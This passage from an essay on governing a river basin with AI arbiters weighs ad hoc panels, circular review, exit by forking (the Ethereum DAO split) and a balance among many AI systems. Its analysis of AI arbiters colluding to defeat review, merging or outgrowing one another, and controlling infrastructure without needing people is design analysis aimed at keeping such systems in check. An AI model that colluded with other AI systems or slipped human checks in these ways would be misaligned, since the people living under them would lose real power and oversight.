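They could form a new panel for each dispute. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body, already uses panels for many cases between foreign investors and governments. Typically each side names one arbitrator and the two sides agree on a third. If the panel is incomplete after 90 days, either side can ask the centre's chairman, who is the president of the World Bank, to fill the empty seats. A rule like this is hard to avoid, since a party that expects to lose would otherwise never agree on the third member. The appointer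 is not an apex, because it decides no cases and acts only after a deadlock. But a side that thinks the appointer favours it has a reason to cause the deadlock.

A sixteenth-century system on the border between England and Scotland worked without a third member. Powell and Stringham describe how the English warden chose six Scottish jurors and the Scottish warden chose six English ones. Each group then judged the other side's complaints. If one side judged unfairly, the other could do the same. This could suit routine claims between the basin's units, which would run in both directions every year. It seems much weaker for a once-in-a-decade emergency, when nobody expects to need the other side's fairness soon.

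Panels that dissolve after each case cannot gather power the way a permanent arbiter can. But different panels would interpret "able to handle it" differently, and units that wanted to plan for droughts might ask for a permanent appeal body, much as the GATT's members replaced their occasional panels with compulsory courts.

Circular review would give the arbiters some consistency without placing one above the others. Arbiter B would review A's rulings, C would review B's, and A would review C's. Each case could be reviewed only once, since otherwise a dispute could go around forever. Each arbiter would then have the last word on some of another's cases but on none of its own.

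But two of the three can defeat the system. If A and B collude, B approves whatever A decides, and A can set aside anything that C decides. Only B's rulings still face honest review. The units could make collusion harder by drawing lots for the reviewer after each ruling. If two of five arbiters colluded, a ruling by one would go to the other for review one time in four. If the arbiters are all copies of one model, the lottery may achieve very little.

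Someone also has to decide which arbiters may join the circle. The units' assembly could do so, which would keep control with the units, but its majority could then exclude an arbiter that a minority trusted, as Cowen and Sutter feared. Each unit might therefore need a guaranteed right to nominate an arbiter.

Neither design settles who operates the gates. To keep one arbiter from winning by default, engineers who answered to no arbiter would have to control the gates, and they would need a rule, agreed before the drought, for what to do when two rulings conflict.

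### Leaving by copying the system

Some systems let people leave without losing anything they had. Ethereum is a public ledger on which people hold a digital currency called ether and run programs that carry out agreements automatically. In 2016 thousands of people put ether into an investment fund on Ethereum called The DAO. That June, someone used a flaw in the fund's code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

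Ethereum had no court to appeal to. Its developers proposed changing the software to move the money to where the investors could reclaim it. Opponents said that the code was the agreement and that nobody should rewrite the ledger, however bad the result. On July 20, most of the network adopted the change. The opponents kept running the old version, which became known as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held ether before the split now held the same amount on both ledgers.

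No judge had to decide who was right, and the majority could not make the minority obey. This was close to ideal exit, and it was possible because copying a ledger takes almost no resources. Even on Ethereum, exit does not work for property outside the ledger, such as dollars in a bank, because copying the ledger does not copy that property. When Ethereum changed its way of confirming transactions in 2022, the companies behind the two largest dollar-backed tokens announced that they would support only the new version.

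A river, like those dollars, cannot be copied. The city and the basin authority could copy the constitution, the water records and even the arbiter, and each could follow its own version. But if the city diverted water because its version allowed it, that water would also be gone for everyone who followed the other version.

Exit therefore works much better for some disputes than for others. Two cities could choose any arbiter they liked for a supply contract between them, and the religious community could choose one for quarrels about who leads its worship. But disputes over the river affect everyone who depends on it, so a unit can really leave the river's arbiter only if it has another source of water, such as a desalination plant. Otherwise the units have to change arbiters together, which is the same as replacing a single arbiter.

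### Many AI systems instead of one

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make the broadest case for having many AI systems. They think civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions with different goals. They would extend its rules of voluntary cooperation to AI systems, so that no single system governs. Each system would be a small part of the whole, held in check by the others, and would have an interest in keeping the rules that let it trade with them.

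Part of their case is that even trying to build a single ruler is dangerous. If one military power believes that another will soon control an AI capable of taking over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible. On a smaller scale, a unit that expected to lose every case before a permanent arbiter might sabotage the arbiter before it took office. With several arbiters on short terms, each appointment would matter less. This is a good argument against a sole arbiter, whether or not it would rule well.

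The chapter's claim that people need not worry about AI systems' goals in such a world is less convincing. It holds only while those systems can get what they want only by agreement, so something has to stop them from using force. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann rely on secure computers and on machines that monitor one another. They also recognize that voluntary cooperation could break down if one system became nearly as big as the rest of the world. The balance itself does not prevent the arbiters from merging or one from outgrowing the others.

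Their model for the shared framework is seL4, a small program at the core of a computer's operating system that lets other programs make requests of each other under fixed rules. The comparison is useful, though perhaps not quite in the way they intend. Such a core is an apex in the sense that it has complete control of the machine. People can accept it because it is small, makes few choices and has been mathematically proved to meet its specification. The basin could give a similar program a few mechanical tasks, such as recording which arbiter each unit had chosen and drawing lots for reviewers, but not the task of deciding what "able to handle it" means.

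A balance among AI systems might also do little for the people who live under it. Superintelligent arbiters that ran their own gates and power stations might compete fiercely over the basin without needing anything from the units. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks and balances among people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. This is safer than having AI systems check only each other, provided the human actors keep some real power.
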